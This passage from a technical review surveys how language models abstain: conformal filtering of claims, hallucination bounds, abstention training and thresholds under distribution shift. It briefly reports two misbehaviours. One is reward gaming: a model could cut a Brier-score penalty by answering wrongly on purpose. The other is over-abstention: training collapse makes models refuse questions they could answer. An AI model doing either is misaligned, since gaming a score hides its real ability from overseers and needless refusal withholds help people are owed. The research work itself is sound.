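An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so it always satisfies the guarantee. The proof depends on this because every calibration answer needs a safe threshold, and when all of an answer's claims are false, the only safe threshold removes all of them. The theorem still holds if the confidence scores are uninformative, but the threshold may then be so high that the system returns almost nothing.

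Suppose 40% of the filtered answers are empty and 10% contain a false claim. The system meets a 10% target, but one in six of the non-empty answers contains a false claim. A developer who reports the guarantee should also report how many answers are empty and how much text the filter leaves in the rest.

The guarantee also does not cover omissions. If the filter removes a true warning that a drug is dangerous with alcohol, the remaining advice may harm someone even if all of it is true.

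One way to avoid deleting so much is to calibrate the distribution from which the model draws its answers, instead of filtering the answers afterwards. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes such a method.

### When the judge is wrong

All these methods need a judge, human or automatic, to decide which calibration answers are right. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that their theorem holds for any judge, including an automatic fact-checker. However, it only limits errors that the chosen judge would recognize. Quach and colleagues accepted a news summary if it shared enough wording with one written by a person, so their guarantee for summaries covers only this overlap, and a summary that meets it can still get a fact wrong.

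A judge's two kinds of mistake have opposite effects:

true error rate = error rate according to the judge + wrong answers that the judge passes − right answers that the judge fails

Each term is a fraction of the same set of answers. Marking right answers as wrong makes the system more cautious than necessary, while accepting wrong ones weakens the guarantee.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured this by checking 100 answers by hand for each of two datasets. On short trivia answers, a simple test of word overlap made no mistakes. On a reasoning dataset with longer answers, two such tests made 13 and 45 mistakes, so they had a language model compare the answers instead. They set its threshold so that it made four mistakes, which means the true error rate may be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. A 5% target therefore permits a true error rate of up to 10%.

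Judge errors affect claim filtering more, because a long answer contains many claims that the judge could get wrong. Suppose 1% of surviving claims, scattered at random, are false but would pass the judge. About 10% of answers with ten surviving claims would then contain at least one such claim, so a certified error rate of 10% could mean a true rate of almost 20%.

Testing the system on new questions won't reveal the problem if the same judge marks the answers. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and also judged their claims against reference answers, some of which came from a language model. If GPT-3.5 has learned a medical myth, it may both repeat the myth and approve it. The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the judge's decisions. Their labels can also supply the correction in the formula above.

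### Why a calibrated model must hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some models will produce falsehoods even if their training data contain none. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is whether Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday.

A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability are about equally common in real text. Suppose a fifth of the facts in the training data appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about a fifth of the facts in future text will then be absent from the training data, so about a fifth of a calibrated model's statements must be new too. But the model can't tell which new statements are true, and there are far more false statements of this kind than true ones. Nearly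 all of its new statements will therefore be false.

For n training facts, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is at least about 19.3% if n is a million, a fifth of the facts appear once, the model is perfectly calibrated, and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. This version assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely, on average, to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a more general version becomes vacuous once the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

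The theorem does not explain why models hallucinate facts that appear many times in their training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or facts that follow from rules, such as sums.

A model can escape the bound by abstaining because its output then no longer matches real text. A system that replaced its doubtful statements with "I don't know" would hallucinate less, but it would also say "I don't know" far more often than people do in real documents. This would raise its miscalibration and so reduce the lower bound on its hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala remark that writers seldom admit in a document that they don't know something, so a model trained only to predict documents will seldom do so either. Developers have to add abstention through later training or a separate selector. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined whether later training encourages abstention.

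This kind of calibration differs from the kind that makes a confidence score trustworthy. A system can accurately estimate that its answer has a 30% chance of being right and still decline to give it. However, the theorem does imply that if half of a model's statements about people's lunches would be false, a selector must withhold at least half of them to eliminate the errors.

### Stopping in mid-answer

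The methods above are applied only after the answer is complete. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention for each token, the words or pieces of words that a model generates one at a time. A monitor estimates how likely the next token is to be hallucinated. The first time its confidence falls below a threshold, the system stops, and the user receives only the text up to that point.

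Coverage can then mean either the share of answers that users receive in full or token-coverage, the average fraction of each answer that they receive. Selective risk is the hallucinated share of the text that users receive, counting each answer's full length as 1. Suppose two answers would each be ten tokens long. The system delivers all of the first, including one hallucinated token, and stops the second after four correct tokens. Users receive half of the answers in full, token-coverage is (1 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 70%, and selective risk is 0.1 ÷ 1.4, or about 7%.

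The monitor in *LEMON* takes as input a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five open-weight models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each of the six was tested once. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the area under the risk–coverage curve averaged 8.9, compared with 12.3 when they used the model's own token probabilities. When Llama-2-13B answered questions from supplied passages, for example, stopping early cut the hallucination rate by more than 43% at a token coverage of 90%, and users would have received 73% of the answers in full. Monitoring added about 6–8% to the generation time per token.

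Stopping early saves computation and needs no extra samples, but it loses every true claim after the stopping point. The remaining text can also mislead. For example, a system might write "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and stop just before "except in the last three months".

Counting tokens can also make errors look rare. If every answer is 50 tokens long and contains one wrong token, such as a year, selective risk is only 2%. Under Mohri and Hashimoto's definition, the error rate would be 100% because every answer contains an error.

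*LEMON* gives definitions and measurements but no guarantee for a chosen threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' rule could provide one for a related quantity, the number of hallucinated tokens a user sees divided by the length of the full answer. This fraction cannot increase as the threshold rises, because a stricter threshold never lets more text through, so a developer could use a calibration set to limit its average. As with whole answers, this would not limit selective risk, because a system that stopped after the first few words of every answer could stay within the limit even if most of those words were wrong.

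## Experiments on whether models know when to abstain

The guarantees on thresholds hold for any confidence score, but how many questions a language model can safely answer depends on how well its score separates right answers from wrong ones, which only experiments can show.

### Five confidence signals

Most studies use one of these signals:

| Signal | Method | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average the log-probabilities that the model gave to the words of its final answer | None |
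| P(True) | Show the model its answer in a new prompt, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short prompt |
| Stated confidence | Have the model write a number after its answer | A few more words |
| Semantic entropy | Sample more answers, group them by meaning and measure how spread out the groups are | Several more answers |
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict from the network's activations whether the answer is right | Labelled answers, once |

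To compute semantic entropy, Zhang and colleagues sample ten answers and group those that entail each other. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. It is 0.80 if seven answers name Tom Felton, two name Daniel Radcliffe and one names Rupert Grint.

A model's stated confidence can be almost useless without special training. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained a model for accuracy alone and found that its stated confidence averaged 100% when it was right and 98% when it was wrong.

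### Training models to say "I don't know"

A developer can instead train the model itself to abstain. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, does this by changing the answers in the model's training data. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one version as a baseline. In that version, the developer samples 256 responses to each training question and replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if none is right. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model learns to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention.

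TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If abstentions also earned −1, training on a group with one abstention and one wrong answer would make neither more likely. A reward of 0 makes the abstention more likely.

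Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions without retrieval. Their average results imply the following:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Coverage | Right answers ÷ all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 85.2% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| R-Tuning | 53.4% | 19.9% | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy | 100% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| TruthRL | 51.5% | 31.0% | 39.8% |

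R-Tuning cut the number of questions Llama answered by more than a third but left selective risk unchanged, so it did no better than declining at random. It worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where risk fell from 73.0% to 53.6%, although coverage fell to 21%. With TruthRL, the same model had lower risk (41.0%) and higher coverage (31.5%) than with R-Tuning.

### Why answer rates get stuck

Raising the reward for abstaining should make TruthRL answer fewer questions. With a reward of r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model with each reward. On TriviaQA, the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the questions. The share answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations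 of model and dataset. In the ninth, it rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased, when it should have fallen.

In another test, models answered nearly everything when abstaining scored −1, the same as an error. Raising the score for abstaining to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little effect.

This is probably partly because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their spread. In a group that contains only abstentions and errors, an abstention therefore gets the same boost whether its reward is −0.9 or 0.5. At −1, abstentions and errors have the same reward, so the boost disappears.

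Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that when a model rarely answers, GRPO trains it as if the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, whatever penalty the developer chose. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but it learns a threshold of 50%.

Che and colleagues also explain a worse failure, in which a model stops answering altogether. If the model answers with probability s, the effect of the reward on its tendency to answer is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% but only about 0.001 when s is 0.1%. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this does little to restore the lost answers because its effect is multiplied by the same factor.

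Their theory says that this collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can take during training.
- The decisions on different questions share parameters, so the hard questions also teach the model to decline the easy ones.

They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 held-out questions that it usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to less than 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also largely stopped answering within ten steps, but it started again after more than 6,000 steps.

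This theory doesn't fully explain TruthRL's results. Zhang and colleagues' TruthRL models answered between 19% and 92% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Their figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B initially got only about a third of Natural Questions right, so answering everything would have lost points. The trained model still answered about half. GRPO's rescaling seems to better explain why the answer rate is moderate but hard to change.

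Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply an abstention threshold only when the model is used. The reward combines a bonus for right answers with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome. The bonus must be large enough to keep the model from answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence has an average penalty of 0.21, but it could reduce this to zero by always giving wrong answers and reporting 0%. In three runs with the small model, the remedy raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

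### Abstention training and thresholds at matched coverage

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared abstention training with thresholds on confidence scores, with both methods answering the same share of questions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

At coverage c, they split selective risk into three parts:

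risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A, answering ability, is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects divided by the number of questions answered. D, distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B initially got about 398 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrong. TruthRL and a threshold on semantic entropy each declined 273 questions:

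| Per 1,000 questions | Semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 398 | 398 |
| Wrong answers declined | 237 | 235 |
| Net wrong answers corrected | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers left | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk (727 answers) | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline, and its advantage came from giving more right answers. The averages over all nine combinations of model and dataset show the same pattern. Distinguishing ability averaged 59.5% for token probability, 74.8% for P(True), 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL. Answering ability averaged 5.1% for TruthRL and zero for the threshold methods, which leave the answers unchanged.

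One weakness of this split is that it classifies TruthRL's abstentions by the starting model's answers. Training may have taught the model the answers to some of the questions it abstained on, but an abstention doesn't show whether the model had learned the answer.

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train the model only for accuracy and then apply a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested this against three kinds of abstention training. One of them, UCPO, adjusts the reward for abstaining during training to prevent collapse. This table gives the average selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model:

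| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, three rewards | 27.4% | 31.2% | 26.0% |

Accuracy training followed by a probe lowered risk by 8.1 points compared with R-Tuning, 9.4 compared with UCPO, and 1.5 compared with TruthRL. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than simply applying a threshold to the model they started from, which makes them hard to justify for questions like these.

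The result against TruthRL is much closer. The combination with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, and its whole average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built as a reasoning model, where it was 5.1 points better. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, the average advantage was only 0.2 points. The stronger argument for a threshold is that the developer can change it at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining.

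Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4–5.9 points but often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially on Llama. Probes held up better because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to each trained model. A developer who keeps the old selector after updating a model may lose much of the benefit. The researchers trained and tested every model and probe on questions from the same dataset, so these results don't show how either approach handles unfamiliar questions.

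### The case for training

Zhang and colleagues' results count against teaching a model when to say "I don't know", but a developer can also train the confidence score itself. Luo and colleagues train a model to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. They pool 1,536 answers and sort them by stated confidence, then reward right answers and penalize wrong ones. The reward and penalty are equal at each rank and increase with confidence, from about 0.7 in the middle of the ranking to 7.9 at the top. Luo and colleagues derive these weights from the area under the risk–coverage curve.

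They compared this with training for accuracy and with training for both accuracy and calibrated probabilities. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| Training goal | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Area under the curve | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.5% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 53.5% | 0.51 | 0.05 |
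| Ranking | 66.0% | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The best-calibrated model was not the best at selection, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. The ranking-trained model also came first or tied for first when Luo and colleagues replaced stated confidence with other scores, so the benefit of ranking training isn't limited to stated confidence.

The ranking-trained model's results on medical exam questions were less convincing. Luo and colleagues chose a threshold for 75% accuracy on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The calibration-trained model missed the target, with 72.2% accuracy on the questions it answered. The ranking-trained model reached 78.9%, but it answered only 3% of the questions, or about 38, and got about eight wrong. With so few answers, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 35%, well above the 25% that the target allows.

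Training can also save computation. Yang and colleagues used macro F1, which weights the two options equally and has a maximum of 1, to score their models' choices between solving and delegating. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The trained model wrote about 151 tokens before deciding, while the other two methods need five full solutions.

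In a separate test, Yang and colleagues' probe, which used only the question, scored 0.71, while the trained model scored 0.85. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' good results with probes, because their probe also used the finished answer.

The training method can damage the ability that the model is supposed to assess. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the labels "solve" and "delegate" alone, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved essentially all of their original performance.

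### Questions that should not get an answer

The experiments so far mostly use questions that have a right answer, which the model may or may not know. Other questions call for abstention however much the model knows. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, the right response is to ask what the dog weighs. This example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The test covers six types, shown here with invented examples:

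| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who will win the World Cup in 2050? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | Who won yesterday's election? |
| Subjective | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| Underspecified context | A train travels at 80 km/h. How long does its journey take? |
| Underspecified intent | When did the war end? |

The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Models from 2024 and early 2025 did well on only one of the six types, questions whose answer nobody knows, and their recall was nearly perfect on one dataset of such questions. Among the other five types, recall was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama's recall hardly changed between 8 and 405 billion parameters.

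Models that were more accurate on answerable questions abstained less on stale questions but more on underspecified mathematics problems. Fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions improved recall on most question types but lowered it for underspecified context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few questions of that type.

A language model judged the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. It counted replies with caveats as abstentions, so a strict definition of abstention does not explain the low scores.

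Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did worse than the ordinary models they were built from. Their recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, their strongest subjects. Giving one of these models more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed flat or fell. The missing information often came up in its reasoning, but it then answered as if nothing were missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models fail to abstain even though their internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable. Training that rewards only correct answers may cause this by favoring definite replies.

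Newer results make the effect of reasoning training less clear. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, ran AbstentionBench on Qwen3-14B before and after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics accuracy | Recall, ordinary prompt | Recall, prompt asking for abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 46.6% | 38.7% | 59.5% |
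| After | 67.2% | 45.2% | 49.9% |

The training increased abstention under an ordinary prompt but made the model less responsive to an instruction to abstain. It started from a raw base model, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, so the two studies measure different changes. The larger Olmo 3 32B, fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, had a recall of 50.7% under an ordinary prompt. These newer open models still answered about half of the questions they should have declined.

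Li and colleagues improved on this by first training Qwen3-14B to judge which of two solutions to a problem was more trustworthy. After the same mathematics training, the model was 2.2 points more accurate in mathematics and 5.6 points higher on F1, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that are appropriate.

### Inside the decision to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer such questions. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for a word that begins a reply such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the difference, called the margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

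The margin predicted whether a question was answerable with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but it favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Rates ranged from 11% for one model to 41% for another. The models also declined 32% of the answerable questions, so a general bias toward answering doesn't fully explain their errors.

Semantic entropy did little better than chance here, with a mean AUROC of 0.53, despite its strong results in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because it measures agreement between replies, and ten replies of "I don't know" agree as well as ten right answers. A signal that detects wrong answers may therefore fail to detect unanswerable questions.

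Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to find which ones drive the decision. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. The components whose gates withstood this pressure made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of the network. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold still left many unsupported answers.

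Under this account, removing the components that favor answering should have made the models abstain more, but it mainly made them answer more. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that, besides favoring answering, these components help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

The circuit still helped improve decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components and used its output to decide whether the model should answer. On held-out questions, decision accuracy rose from 69.2% with the model's own margin to 81.4%, and unnecessary abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of the answerable questions. An equally large network trained on randomly chosen components reached only 69.4%, so the gain depended on using the circuit. The improvement over earlier detectors was smaller, since the best of them, which uses the model's full activations,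 averaged 79.2%.

The small network also worked on two datasets not used in its training. It made better decisions than the margin for all ten models and for two larger ones, by an average of 6.9 points.

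## Experiments with shifted inputs

Distribution shift can harm a selector in two ways. The confidence score may stop ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the system then needs a better score. If the ranking still holds but the error rate at the old threshold changes, the system needs a new threshold.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied how to rank a model's answers by how likely they are to be correct. They trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The model's own probabilities ranked the answers poorly because it was overconfident on unfamiliar questions. In a mixture, an overconfident error can outrank a correct answer to a familiar question, so a confidence threshold high enough to reject the error also rejects the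 correct answer.

They therefore trained a separate selector to predict the model's errors. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions, compared with 48% using the model's probabilities. For every 1,000 questions, that is 64 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones. Training the selector on the model's behavior in one unfamiliar domain helped even when the test questions came from another, which is encouraging because developers can't collect examples from a domain they haven't foreseen. But comparing two scores at the same accuracy only measures how well they rank answers. Most of the newer experiments concern the separate problem of choosing a threshold in advance that will give 80% accuracy.

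### Claim filtering with the wrong calibration data

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Mohri and Hashimoto's method for removing doubtful claims from long answers. They used biographies, about 1,000 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 search queries. The model always received a reference text with enough information to answer, so the tests did not cover retrieval failures. Factuality was the share of filtered answers with no false claims, and an empty answer counted as having none.

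The first experiment compared two calibration sets. One had 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, with claims that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. The other had 50 questions that the tested model had answered. Calibrating on GPT-4's claims could leave factuality below the target, especially when the target was high, with a large drop in mathematics. Some scores that check whether the reference text supports a claim kept Qwen3-4B on target, but they did so by removing many more true claims. These scores behaved differently with Llama and SmolLM2 models.

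Part of the drop may come from a change of judge, since GPT-5-nano labelled the test claims. The calibration set also had only 50 examples. With a 90% target, the true rate varies by about 4 points between calibration sets of that size, even without a shift.

Chen and colleagues replaced 0, 10, 25 or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote the replacements to resemble plausible hallucinations, and the researchers kept only those that a model judged it could have produced itself. As the replacement rate rose, factuality dropped sharply, below the target. Setting very high targets recovered some of the lost factuality but removed many true claims.

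A filter can catch most planted claims and still fail this test, because an answer fails if even one planted claim survives. Suppose each answer has 20 claims and a filter independently catches each planted claim with 90% probability. If planted claims replace 10% of the originals, the filter has an 81% chance of catching them all. That chance falls to 59% when they replace 25%, and to 35% when they replace 50%.

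A developer who expects false claims can plant some in the calibration set. Chen and colleagues tested this on answers in which 25% of the claims were planted. Factuality stayed far below the target when 10% of the calibration claims were planted. Raising that share to 25% restored factuality to the target but left many more answers empty.

The filter's cut-off depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer, and that score tends to be higher when answers contain more false claims. Suppose the scores of false claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A 90% target then gives a cut-off of about 0.90 with one false claim per answer and about 0.98 with five. If a new answer has ten true claims with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the chance that the filter removes all ten rises from 11% to 65%. Some of the restored factuality therefore comes from answers that contain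 no information for the user.

### Empty sets as a warning

In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) found a failure that a developer could notice without labeled data. In the first step of Li's security agent, a language model classifies network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. Conformal prediction then turns the model's probabilities into a set of labels, with a target set coverage of 95%.

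Li fine-tuned and calibrated six open-weight models on one dataset of network traffic and tested them on another, in both directions. None of the prediction sets contained the right label in any of the 12 combinations, each of which had 2,000 test cases. Poor accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because two of the models still ranked the right label first in 77–78% of cases in one direction.

The models' confidence on familiar traffic was close to 1, so calibration set a cut-off close to 1, which was too strict for the new data. For one version of Qwen-3 32B, a label needed a probability of at least 0.988 to enter the set, but the highest probability the model gave any correct label in the new data was 0.866.

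As a result, 96–100% of the sets were empty, compared with about 4% on familiar traffic. An empty set always misses the right label, so sets that miss at most 5% of the time can be empty at most 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of five empty sets in a row would be about one in three million if the cases were independent.

For a system that abstains when the set is empty, this failure is fairly safe, but it would send nearly all the traffic to human analysts, including the 78% that Gemma-2 9B classified correctly. The few remaining answers would all be wrong, since Gemma returned about 86 non-empty sets in 2,000 cases and none contained the right label.

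The warning also depends on the model becoming less confident. If a model is confidently wrong about new inputs, its sets will look normal.

### Moving the threshold

Researchers have tested several responses to shift, which differ in what they do and what data they need:

| Method | Response to shift | Data from the new domain | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by similarity | Corrects the threshold | Unlabelled questions | Larger answer sets |
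| Certify or refuse | Corrects the threshold, or declines to certify one | Unlabelled questions | Certified 8 of 1,024 simulated settings |
| Stricter fixed threshold | Neither detects nor corrects | None | 3–4 points of coverage |
| Monitoring | Detects | The system's own inputs and decisions | False alarms in up to 10% of unshifted streams |
| Gated adaptation | Corrects the model and threshold | 560 labelled examples per domain | Rejected some useful updates |

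**Reweighting** gives more influence to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If there are equally many of each, and the classifier gives an old question odds of 3 to 1 of being new, its weight w is 3. The cut-off q is the lowest calibration score at which

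total weight of scores up to q ≥ (1 − α) · (total weight + largest weight)

If every weight is 1, the method is ordinary conformal prediction. The largest weight appears a second time as a safety margin. When one calibration question has more than a ninth of the total weight, no score satisfies the condition for a 90% target, so the prediction set includes every possible answer.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with set coverage well below the 90% target, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised every model's median set coverage and helped most where the shortfall was largest. It also made the sets somewhat larger. A system that answers only when one candidate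 remains will usually abstain more often with larger sets, although it can now answer if a set that was empty gains a single candidate.

The results were similar with three ways of representing questions and three classifiers. But under the theorem, set coverage can still fall short by an amount that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the new domain, and measuring that difference requires labelled answers. Reweighting corrects for a change in which questions people ask, but not for a model that is more often confidently wrong on new questions that look like old ones.

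**Certify-or-refuse rules** add a minimum coverage, so a system can't pass by abstaining on almost everything. The method in *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a threshold that meets both a cap on selective risk and a minimum coverage in the new domain. It works as follows:

1. Divide the possible questions into groups in advance, and estimate how much more or less common each group is in the new domain.
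2. For each threshold, use labelled old examples to compute an upper bound on selective risk under the new mix, with an allowance for errors in the estimated weights.
3. Use unlabelled new questions to compute a lower bound on coverage.
4. Output a threshold that passes both tests. If there is none, refuse to certify and report which test failed.

This is the reweighting that could correct the English and Welsh error rates, with added allowances for statistical error. The guarantee assumes that the right answers have not changed and that each group grows or shrinks as a whole. Liu and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. If the developer knows only a limit on how much more common any question has become, there are requirements that no valid procedure can reliably certify, however much data it has.

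In simulations of 1,024 settings, the method never certified a threshold that broke either requirement. It certified thresholds in 583 settings with the exact weights, but in 8 with estimated weights. A version that used estimates without allowances certified thresholds in all 1,024 settings, and its error rate was demonstrably too high in 662 of them. The number of labelled examples needed also grows quickly as the minimum coverage approaches the highest coverage the model can achieve at the permitted risk. In one family of simulations, halving the gap between the two took about four times as many examples.

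On a real shift, from SQuAD to NewsQA's questions about news articles, the method did not return a threshold. A later analysis estimated that no threshold would meet both requirements. If so, more data wouldn't help, and the operator would need a better model or a less demanding target.

### A cautious threshold without new data

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined certified abstention with monitoring and retraining for models that choose from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. A simple classifier estimated the chance of error from signals such as the highest probability, its lead over the next option and the number of options. The researchers trained the classifier on familiar tasks and two "proxy" tasks that stood in for future shifts. They then certified an abstention threshold with Clopper–Pearson bounds and fixed-sequence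 testing, starting from the strictest candidate.

The experiments covered nine shifted environments, with three training runs each. The table shows how many of the 27 tests exceeded a 10% target for selective risk, with average coverage in brackets. "Pooled" thresholds use the familiar and proxy data together.

| Score and threshold | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, pooled | 15 (43%) | 5 (56%) |
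| Conformal set with one candidate | 14 (54%) | 9 (74%) |
| Learned score, pooled | 5 (38%) | 3 (56%) |
| Learned score, stricter of separate familiar and proxy thresholds | 3 (35%) | 2 (52%) |

The learned score and the highest probability ranked errors almost equally well, so the difference came mainly from the threshold. The researchers suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability doesn't suit tasks with very different numbers of options. A probability of 0.6 is only slightly above chance with two options but far above it with 77.

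Conformal sets did badly partly because they guarantee set coverage rather than selective risk. But the learned score isn't always worth the extra effort. On a third model, Phi-4-mini, which the researchers did not fine-tune, selective risk never exceeded the 10% target when the highest probability was used as the score.

Under some shifts, few decisions were reliable enough to select. On two sets of questions with many options, about banking and financial news, even the small model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30–60% of the time. With a strict error target of 5%, thresholds certified on familiar data alone led the small model to abstain on every shifted input, so it made no errors only because it gave no answers.

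### Detecting a shift and detecting harm

Saeed and colleagues also tested whether monitoring could raise an alarm in time. Each stream had 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 more, some or all of them shifted. When all the later inputs came from a new domain, two detectors caught 97–99% of the changes, taking about 13 inputs on average. One measured each input's distance from familiar ones, and the other used the learned estimate of error.

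The same detectors almost never detected a change in how often each answer was the correct one, such as a news feed in which one category of story became up to 100 times as common as another, because each story still looked familiar. A simpler test compared how often each label appeared in the model's last 50 decisions with its usual frequency. It caught 95% of these changes for the small model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams, respectively, above the intended 5%.

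An alarm shows that inputs or decisions have changed, but the change may be harmless. The fine-tuned small model was more accurate on the altered news feed, where it got 89–90% of the stories right, than on its familiar mix of tasks, where it scored 78.5%.

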